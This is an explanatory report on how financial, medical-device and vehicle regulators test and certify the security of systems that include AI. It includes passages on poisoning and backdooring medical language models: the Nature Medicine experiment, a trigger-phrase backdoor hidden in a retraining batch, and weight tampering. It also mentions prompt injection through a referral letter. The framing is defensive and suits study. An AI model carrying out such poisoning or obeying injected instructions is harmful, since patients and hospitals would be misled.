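1. The authority notifies the firm, which sets up a small control team. The staff who defend the network do not know about the test.
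2. The control team proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope. The test takes place on live systems.
3. An intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how, and writes scenarios.
4. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login that a real attacker would eventually have obtained.
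5. The defenders learn of the test and go through the attack with the testers. The firm then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.
6. The authority confirms that the firm carried out the test as required, so that authorities in other countries can accept it.

A firm can receive the confirmation even if the testers broke into everything, so an assessor needs the findings and the repair plan.

The test covers AI only if it supports a function within the scope. Even then, the testers may choose an easier way in and never test the AI. A bank whose AI assistant prepares payments could ask for a scenario that starts with a malicious invoice. If a shared supplier is in scope, several firms can test it together, which would also suit a language model that many banks use.

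The Bank of England's CBEST programme began in 2014 and influenced TIBER-EU, the European framework on which DORA's tests are modelled. CBEST also starts with threat intelligence and ends with a repair plan, and the firms hire accredited testers. It has no fixed legal interval between tests, whereas DORA's is three years. The regulators choose the firms and the timing, so they can test a firm sooner if it worries them, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether a given bank is overdue. The Bank publishes common findings without naming the firms.

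### Direct oversight of suppliers

A bank has little bargaining power against a cloud company that serves thousands of other customers. The EU and Britain now both designate critical suppliers, though British officials had worried about this imbalance for years before they acted. HM Treasury (2024) traces the British regime to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which concluded in 2021 that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability.

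| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets | The Treasury |
| First designations | November 2025 | In force from 13 July 2026 |
| Designated companies | 19, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
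| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Main tools | Requests for information, inspections, recommendations | Binding rules, annual self-assessments, scenario tests, reviews by outside experts |

The European authorities began with the firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists some of the companies they chose. The British list comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

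European overseers can fine a supplier that refuses to give them information or let them in, but they cannot fine it for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier, which would be hard if the banks had no alternative supplier. The overseers started with only about 30 supervisors for the 19 companies, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubted how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies, even where it had designated their European subsidiaries.

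British regulators can set requirements directly for the suppliers. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* describes the annual self-assessments and review meetings, and adds that from 2027 financial firms will have to report more about their own suppliers. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* stresses that banks keep all their existing outsourcing duties. A bank therefore cannot answer an assessor's question about its cloud by saying that the Bank of England supervises the provider, and the same is true of supervision under DORA.

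In the United States, federal banking agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. They do not have to designate a company first.

### The AI developers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes. None of the first four companies the Treasury designated is mainly a developer of AI models.

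The EU may also come to supervise AI developers directly. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for direct supervision in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead oversight under DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Suppliers can apply voluntarily, but the officials gave no timetable.

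Designation depends on how essential a supplier is and how easily firms could replace it. A bank can sometimes switch language models and retest its safeguards faster than it can move its records to another cloud, which weakens the case for designating a model developer. But the registers may understate how many banks depend on a developer if many use its model through software companies and have not recorded the whole chain of suppliers.

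Supervisors have become more outspoken about these risks during 2026. In a joint statement reported in August, the three European authorities called for stronger governance and more consistent supervision of the cyber risks from advanced AI models (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). Their autumn risk update listed external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU's financial system (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies*, 2026). In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

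### Singapore's principles

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) takes a broader approach to AI than the American agencies. The guidelines it put out for consultation in November 2025 would cover all financial institutions and every kind of AI, including generative AI and agents. An institution would list its uses of AI and rate each one by the harm it could do, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how much testing, human oversight and monitoring the system needs. The board and senior managers would be accountable for the result.

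The proposal sets no pass marks and requires no attack tests, so two banks could test similar assistants very differently and both believe they had followed it. But MAS would not need to rewrite it each time a new kind of AI appears. MAS guidelines are not binding law either, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk. The American agencies have ruled out even criticizing banks for not following their guidance.

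### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, after hijacking one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the company's account:

- **June:** An engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on what.
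- **September:** A fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, of 233 million units of the currency XRP. They then took other currencies, including bitcoin.

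By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The other steps, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, did not need AI. It is unclear how much the tool contributed, and the attackers might have reached the two developers some other way.

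The controls described above would have applied very unevenly. Abu Dhabi's Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) licenses Binance's global platform, so the table also considers what each control could have done for a similar firm that the control covers.

| Control | Would it have applied to the platform? | What it could do for a similar firm |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | No. It is for banks, and excludes generative AI and agents | Little, since validators check a model's results and not who can take it over |
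| DORA's general security rules | Only to a company authorised in the EU | Require limits on access and monitoring for unusual activity |
| Threat-led penetration test | Only if an EU authority had selected the firm; CBEST is similar | Show how an attacker could get from one laptop to the wallets |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | No. The hijacked tool was Binance's own | Little, unless the weakness lay in a supplier's service |
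| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Only to an institution that MAS regulates | Put the tool in an inventory and prompt questions about its risks |

The penetration test looks the most useful. The control team could give testers an infected laptop as a leg-up, so they would not have to deceive an employee with a fake job offer, which they might hesitate to do. The testers could then look for a way to the service that authorises transfers, and might have found both the AI tool and the excessive permission. A test every three years could still have missed them if Binance had introduced the tool after the last one.

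An assessor can do part of this work without a red team, by listing what each internal AI tool can read, change or run, and who can give it instructions. The assessor can then assume that an attacker controls one employee's computer and work out what the attacker could do with the tool. If the tool can install software on a colleague's machine, the firm should treat it like an administrator's account, even if staff only use it to save time.

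Supervision of the firm did not prevent the theft either. The FSRA had authorised the platform in December 2025, ten months before the theft. It is now examining how Binance approves vendors and splits funds between hot wallets and offline "cold" storage, according to EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi FSRA Reviews Binance Controls After $6.34B Hack* (2026). CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi regulator reviews Binance governance and wallets* (2026) describes the review as fact-finding, not enforcement.

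The question about wallets matters because all the stolen money came from hot (online) wallets. An exchange that holds $100 billion and keeps 5% of it online can lose at most $5 billion from hot wallets, however badly its other defences fail, as long as nothing automatically refills them during the attack. Keeping less online makes large withdrawals slower for customers. The exchange also needs a way to stop every transfer at once. At Binance, some unauthorised transfers continued after the company halted customer withdrawals.

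## Healthcare: clearing AI medical devices for sale

A company that makes AI for diagnosing patients usually needs permission before selling it, unlike a bank that introduces a new fraud detector. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants that permission itself, after reviewing evidence on the individual product, including its security.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the devices uses generative AI.

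A device can be on the list without evidence that it helps patients. Lunde searched trial registers and journals for every AI device authorised by early December 2025 and found that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). This matters for security too, because a hospital that does not know how well a device normally performs will struggle to notice tampering.

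### Three routes to the market

Suppose a company makes software that reads chest X-rays and moves those showing a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. The software could reach the American market by one of three main routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
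| De Novo request | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | Controls set by the FDA are enough to keep it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device is safe and effective, usually on evidence from clinical trials |

The X-ray tool would take the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do, because similar tools are already on sale.

Comparing a new device with an older one could be a weak test of security, since the older device may predate the attacks the new one faces. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in force since 3 February, gives the example of a manufacturer seeking clearance for nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, it would probably find the new device not equivalent to the old one, which blocks the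 sale.

### What section 524B requires

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to "cyber devices" since March 2023. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines these as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA reads this broadly and treats a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

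The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will handle and disclose reports from outside researchers;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- supply patches on a regular, justified cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
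- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

HHS, the FDA's parent department, describes a tool that checks these lists for missing entries and known vulnerabilities. If researchers find a vulnerability in a widely used image-processing library, a hospital with the same lists can quickly see which of its devices use that library. But the statute requires the lists to cover only software components. The X-ray tool's list could be complete and still omit the pre-trained model that the company adapted or the training images.

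These duties apply when a manufacturer files an application, so a hospital may still be running devices cleared before March 2023 that have no bill of materials or patching plan. If the manufacturer changes such a device enough to need a new application, the duties apply then.

### The security file

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to satisfy the statute some other way. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the whole system in which the device works, including update servers and hospital networks. Part of this description covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. For example, if every bedside monitor on a network restarted together, there might not be enough nurses to watch all the patients.

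The FDA recommends testing devices with deliberately malformed inputs ("fuzz testing"), searching for ways to chain small vulnerabilities together, and penetration testing. The penetration report should state who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they covered, how long they took and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit that firm's original report, which makes it harder to leave out embarrassing findings. After release, the FDA suggests testing at regular intervals, such as once a year.

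A hospital does not automatically receive this file, but it should be able to get the security information the FDA recommends for the labelling, such as the network ports the device uses, its bill of materials, the format of its logs and the date support ends. An assessor at the hospital can also ask for the penetration test report, but may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see it.

### Poisoning, evasion and model theft

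The guidance on cybersecurity covers devices of every kind. In January 2025 the FDA published a separate draft on AI devices, which includes a section on attacks against the model. Applied to the X-ray tool, its main suggestions look like this:

| Attack | What it could look like | Controls to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone relabels X-rays of collapsed lungs as normal before training | Authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, checking hashes |
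| Evasion | Someone subtly alters a stored X-ray so that the model misses the collapse | Training on manipulated images, strict checks on inputs |
| Theft or inversion | Someone copies the model through its answers, or extracts patients' data | Watermarks in the model, and "differential privacy", which limits what it reveals about any one person |

A watermark can help prove that a rival's model is a copy, but it does not stop anyone from making the copy. Training on manipulated images can make a model less accurate on ordinary ones. If the X-ray tool's detection rate fell by two percentage points, it would miss 20 more of every 1,000 collapsed lungs. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they manage this trade-off.

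The draft's minimum tests are the same fuzz and penetration tests, and a manufacturer could pass both without testing evasion. Fuzz testing mostly shows whether malformed files crash the software, but an evasion attack uses a valid file that the software reads normally and the model misjudges. A penetration tester may break into the server without trying to fool the model. An assessor should therefore look for a separate evasion test.

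The draft is stronger on the model's origins. It asks for the data set behind any pre-trained model and how the manufacturer obtained the model, which partly fills the gap in the bill of materials. It also asks about differences between the tested version and the one on sale.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made the final version of its AI guidance a priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Manufacturers cannot safely wait for it. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic rise in reviewers' questions about matters such as data poisoning. Some of these questions concern products that do not connect to the internet and for which the FDA had never asked for security documents.

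### Updating a model without a new application

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. This rule suits a scanner better than an AI model, which its developer could improve every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Its final guidance on these plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan can accompany an application on any of the three routes, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

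A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

The X-ray company might plan to retrain its model every three months on images from new scanners. It could promise to release only versions that find at least 94% of the collapsed lungs in a locked test set of 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. The company could not then release a version that found 91%. If it wanted the tool to detect broken ribs as well, it would need a new application, because that would change what the device is for.

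The arrangement gets improvements to patients faster, but the FDA approves a procedure and may never examine the models it produces. Suppose someone slips 300 X-rays into a quarterly training batch, each showing a collapsed lung and a small mark in one corner but labelled "normal". The model may learn to ignore collapsed lungs whenever the mark is present. The locked test set contains no such marks, so the new version could still score 95% and go out to every customer.

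Requiring an application for each update might not catch this either. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it leaves the software's structure and connections alone, and it accepts a shorter security file for such changes. That makes sense for a corrected formula but less so for retraining, which is when poisoned data gets in. The FDA says it will still take known security concerns into account.

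An assessor should therefore check that the plan's testing procedure covers security as well as accuracy, including who can add training images, how the company checks their source, and how it would return to the old version.

### Devices that use generative AI

Language models do not fit this process easily, because the same question can produce different answers and a single model can attempt thousands of tasks. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. The agency stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA also plans to issue draft guidance this fiscal year.

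The paper poses 26 questions, including some about AI agents and about "master files" for general-purpose models, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). With a master file, a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information directly, and device makers could refer to it without seeing it. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. Master files could be useful for security because a small device company rarely knows how a large developer protected its training data.

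The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Monitoring can reveal a model that gradually gets worse, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor that affects one patient in 50,000. Against deliberate attacks, it would therefore be a poor substitute for demanding tests before sale.

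### Europe and Britain

In the EU, the X-ray company would go to a notified body instead of a government agency. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, which requires a notified body. The regulation requires manufacturers to take information security into account and to set minimum IT requirements for the networks their devices run on, but it does not mention poisoning or evasion.

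Article 15 of the AI Act will extend the requirements to those attacks, but it will not apply to devices on the product route until 2 August 2028. The July 2026 amendment left medical devices under the Act's direct requirements. Medical device makers cannot meet Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, as other manufacturers can, because that Act does not cover medical devices.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed putting the AI requirements for medical devices into the sector's own law, as the EU now does for machinery. Manufacturers would then follow one set of rules instead of two, but hospitals would depend on the Commission writing equivalent security requirements in time. The proposal would also move more software into the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products without an outside examiner. Until the reform passes, a manufacturer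 planning a launch in 2028 should prepare for Article 15.

Britain still uses regulations modelled on older EU directives. These put much medical software in the lowest risk class, which needs no outside assessment. Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. In 2024 its medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the AI Airlock to find out where these rules fail for AI. In the Airlock, companies, the MHRA and the health service work together on a product's regulatory problems, using simulations or real clinical settings.

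In one pilot project, Philips used generative AI to draft the conclusions of radiology reports. In another, Newton's Tree looked at how hospitals could monitor AI tools after installing them. A second phase, with seven technologies, followed in autumn 2025. The trials have concentrated on problems such as invented findings and declining performance. Taking part does not authorise a product, so a supplier that mentions the Airlock to buyers still has to produce its certificate and security tests.

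### Poisoning a medical language model

The best-known experiment on attacks of this kind concerns language models. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles, mixed these into a large public collection of training text and trained new models on the result.

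In one test, researchers replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text, or one million of 100 billion tokens, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the original text. The effect on each answer is small, but a hospital group whose staff ask thousands of questions a day would see it often.

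The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. These tests mostly ask multiple-choice questions across all of medicine, so they can easily miss false beliefs about one subject. A high score on a medical licensing exam is therefore no evidence that a supplier's model was trained on clean data.

The proposed defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. Software breaks each answer into claims, such as "drug A treats disease B", and flags any that it cannot find in a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that are correct, so the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. If the database is out of date, the method could flag a correct statement about a new drug.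 It would also miss an answer that leaves out an essential warning.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100, assuming that the attacker needs the same share of the training data as in their experiments. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, which suggests that the estimate could be too high. But their attack only had to make a model respond to a rare trigger phrase. An attacker spreading false claims about vaccines has to counteract all the accurate text on the subject, so the share of poisoned data may matter more in that case.

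An attacker can also change a model's weights directly, without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (October 2024) describes altering 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false biomedical facts, a method tested on 1,025 facts. The model kept its performance on other medical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model can detect such tampering by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published, but only if the attacker changed the file after the hash was published. This comparison can't detect poisoned training data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (October 2025) also describes attacks through prompts, which require no access to the weights or training data.

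### AI that device law does not cover

Hospitals already use language models, but none is on the FDA's list because device law depends on a product's intended use. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if doctors use it that way. In 2016 Congress also excluded administrative software and some tools that advise clinicians from the definition of a medical device. An advisory tool is excluded only if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and the clinician can review the reasons for its advice. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exclusion in January 2026.

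A hospital can still depend heavily on the excluded systems. If an attacker disabled the software that schedules operating theatres, the hospital might have to cancel surgery for days. An AI assistant that summarises referral letters could follow an instruction hidden in one of them and leave out a patient's allergy.

Hospitals usually have to assess these systems themselves. American privacy rules require them to analyse the risks to electronic patient records, but not to test a model by attacking it. In the EU, NIS2 requires larger hospitals to manage the cyber risks of all their systems, and the AI Act covers a few uses outside device law, such as emergency triage. The English health service has procurement criteria for clinical safety, data protection and technical security, and expects both the supplier and the hospital to keep a clinical safety file.

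A hospital with a small security team cannot test every tool in depth, so it should start with the unauthorised ones that could do the most damage. A chatbot that answers parking questions needs little attention, but an assistant that can write to patient records or send prescriptions should get a prompt-injection test before it goes live. Staff also need a way to keep working if they have to switch the assistant off.

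## Transport: type approval against manufacturers' self-certification

A carmaker needs a government authority's approval, which covers cybersecurity, before it can sell a new model in Europe. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and the regulator intervenes later if something goes wrong. Manufacturers often sell much the same car in both markets, so road vehicles allow a fairly direct comparison between state certification and self-regulation.

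The EU AI Act so far adds little to the European system. Cars, trains and aircraft, like machinery, come under Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 will affect them only through new rules that the European Commission writes under the laws specific to each sector. Until then, the security of the AI in a car depends mainly on two United Nations regulations, No. 155 on cybersecurity and No. 156 on software updates.

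### Certificate, approval, monitoring

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers both regulations under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne.

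The manufacturer first applies for a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the approval authority or a testing organisation working for it checks that the manufacturer has processes for finding and treating risks, testing its vehicles, managing suppliers and responding to attacks. These processes must cover a model from its development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate is valid for up to three years.

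With the certificate, the manufacturer can apply for approval of a vehicle type by submitting its risk assessment, protective measures and test results. The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to confirm that the measures are in place. It tests only a sample of the measures and concentrates on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The authority may look further, but it could easily miss a risk that the manufacturer wrongly rated as low.

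After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on the attacks it has detected and confirms that its measures still work. The authority can demand repairs or withdraw the certificate. If it withdraws the certificate, the company could lose approval for every vehicle type that relied on it. This threat is powerful, but an authority may hesitate to stop a large carmaker's sales over one flaw.

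The authority's powers over old cars are less clear. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request to UNECE's experts for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, including some under Regulation 155. Cars commonly stay on the road for more than a decade after their model goes out of production.

Manufacturers can choose which country's authority to apply to, so the least demanding authority could attract more applications. Regulation 155 is meant to prevent this by having authorities review each other. Before granting its first approval, an authority must upload a document describing its methods and minimum standards to a shared database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. The Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) is one such document. Assessors can use these documents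 to judge how thorough a particular approval is likely to have been.

A company that supplies only the car's vision model cannot get its own approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can, and that they must pass security requirements down to their suppliers. A supplier's claim that its component is "R155-approved" is therefore false.

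Regulation 156 follows the same pattern for software updates. An authority certifies the manufacturer's update process and then approves the vehicle type. The manufacturer has to protect updates against tampering, keep track of the software in each type and check before each update whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. This is hard to judge for AI because a retrained vision model can change when a car brakes without adding or removing any feature. An assessor should ask to see how the manufacturer decided that its last few AI model updates did not need a new approval.

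### Attacks on the car's AI

UNECE wrote Regulation 155 with conventional hacking in mind. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and its list of threats begins with attacks on the manufacturer's servers. Some attacks on AI do not touch a component. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph.

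The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could insist on an evasion test. But two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether tape on a sign is a cybersecurity risk or a limitation of the camera. The approval mark does not show which view the authority took, so an assessor has to check whether the risk assessment covers evasion.

### The American system

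The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It does not approve vehicles before sale. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the standards, and NHTSA may test some vehicles later. NHTSA (2020) has confirmed that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if the agency's test procedures would not work on it, as can happen with unusual designs.

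None of the federal standards covers cybersecurity, and NHTSA offers only voluntary guidance on it. Companies also need no special federal permission for automated driving. NHTSA states that they may already put automated vehicles on public roads if they comply with the existing standards and state law.

| | UN type approval | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority audits the company and approves each vehicle type | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
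| Cybersecurity | Binding requirements | Voluntary guidance, but a dangerous flaw can count as a safety defect |
| After sale | Yearly reports to the authority | Crash reports, complaints and investigations |
| Strongest sanctions | Withdrawal of the approval | Recalls and fines |
| Main weakness | The authority relies on the manufacturer's documents and a small sample of tests | The regulator usually learns of a problem once the vehicles are on the road |

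Recalls can deal with a security flaw quickly once it is public. In July 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and cut its transmission on a highway while a journalist was driving. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of the journalist's article. But the company had sold those vehicles without any outside check of their security, and it was lucky that researchers, rather than attackers, found the flaw.

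### Whether approved cars are harder to attack

Regulation 155 has kept some cars off the market. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because redesigning its electronics to comply would have cost too much, but it kept selling the car elsewhere. An older model can fail simply because the manufacturer did not follow the required process when developing it, so the withdrawal does not show that the Macan was easy to hack.

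Measuring the effect of type approval on security would require equally skilled testers to spend the same amount of time attacking comparable cars with and without approval. Counting published hacks would be misleading, because researchers prefer to attack popular brands and companies with good monitoring find more of their own flaws. Any difference between Europe and the United States may also be small, because a manufacturer that secures a model for Europe has little reason to remove the protection from the American version.

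The Cruise and Waymo cases involved safety incidents rather than attacks, so they cannot be used to answer this question. They do show how much regulators can find out after an incident and how quickly they can act, which would matter just as much after an attack.

### Cruise: what the regulators were not told

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Surve and colleagues, who applied their audit method to the crash, note that the car had lost track of where she was and that remote staff could not intervene before it finished pulling over.

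Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video Cruise showed it the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by the company concluded later that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and had not told the officials about the dragging.

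The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The regulators punished the company, but for three weeks the cars kept running with the same programmed manoeuvre. Type approval would not necessarily have helped, because the yearly reports under Regulation 155 also come from the manufacturer. A record that the company cannot edit would help. Regulation 155 requires vehicles to log data for investigating attacks, but the manufacturer holds the logs, and an authority has to know about an incident before it can ask for them.

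### Waymo: a fault that came back

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had trouble with closed freeway lanes twice in 2026. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It suspended freeway rides and updated the software. At the end of July the cars were about to return to the Bay Area's freeways, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

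The fault came back within about two months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, on 5 November according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

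On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did not announce the ban until six days later. To return, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

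Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, one over the closed lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reported on 30 November that one of the faults still had no final fix.

The state permit was the fastest tool, because the DMV could restrict it two days after the last three incidents. The federal recall in June had left the repair to Waymo, and federal law did not require an independent test before the cars went back on the freeway. California came closer to European practice than the national system did, because it could withhold permission until the company produced evidence.

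A type-approval test might well have missed the fault too. The 4,488 vehicles had 11 incidents in 40 days, or about one per 16,000 vehicle-days if the whole fleet was in service. An authority that drove one car for a month would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing the fault. Testers who deliberately sent the car towards closed lanes would have been far more likely to find it, but they would have had to think of closed lanes as a risk.

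### Fewer injuries, and what the figures leave out

Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. By Waymo's own figures, they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for comparable human drivers.

An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found nearly the same over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS is an American research institute funded by insurers. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds serious enough for a police report. The second figure ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

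These results do not contradict the freeway ban. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure does not measure how the cars behave there, and a fleet that is safer than human drivers on city streets can still endanger road workers on a freeway.

IIHS is more critical of the federal data. Companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes the same limit for this kind of study. The institute's researchers discarded hundreds of duplicate reports and judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes would normally have been reported to the police.

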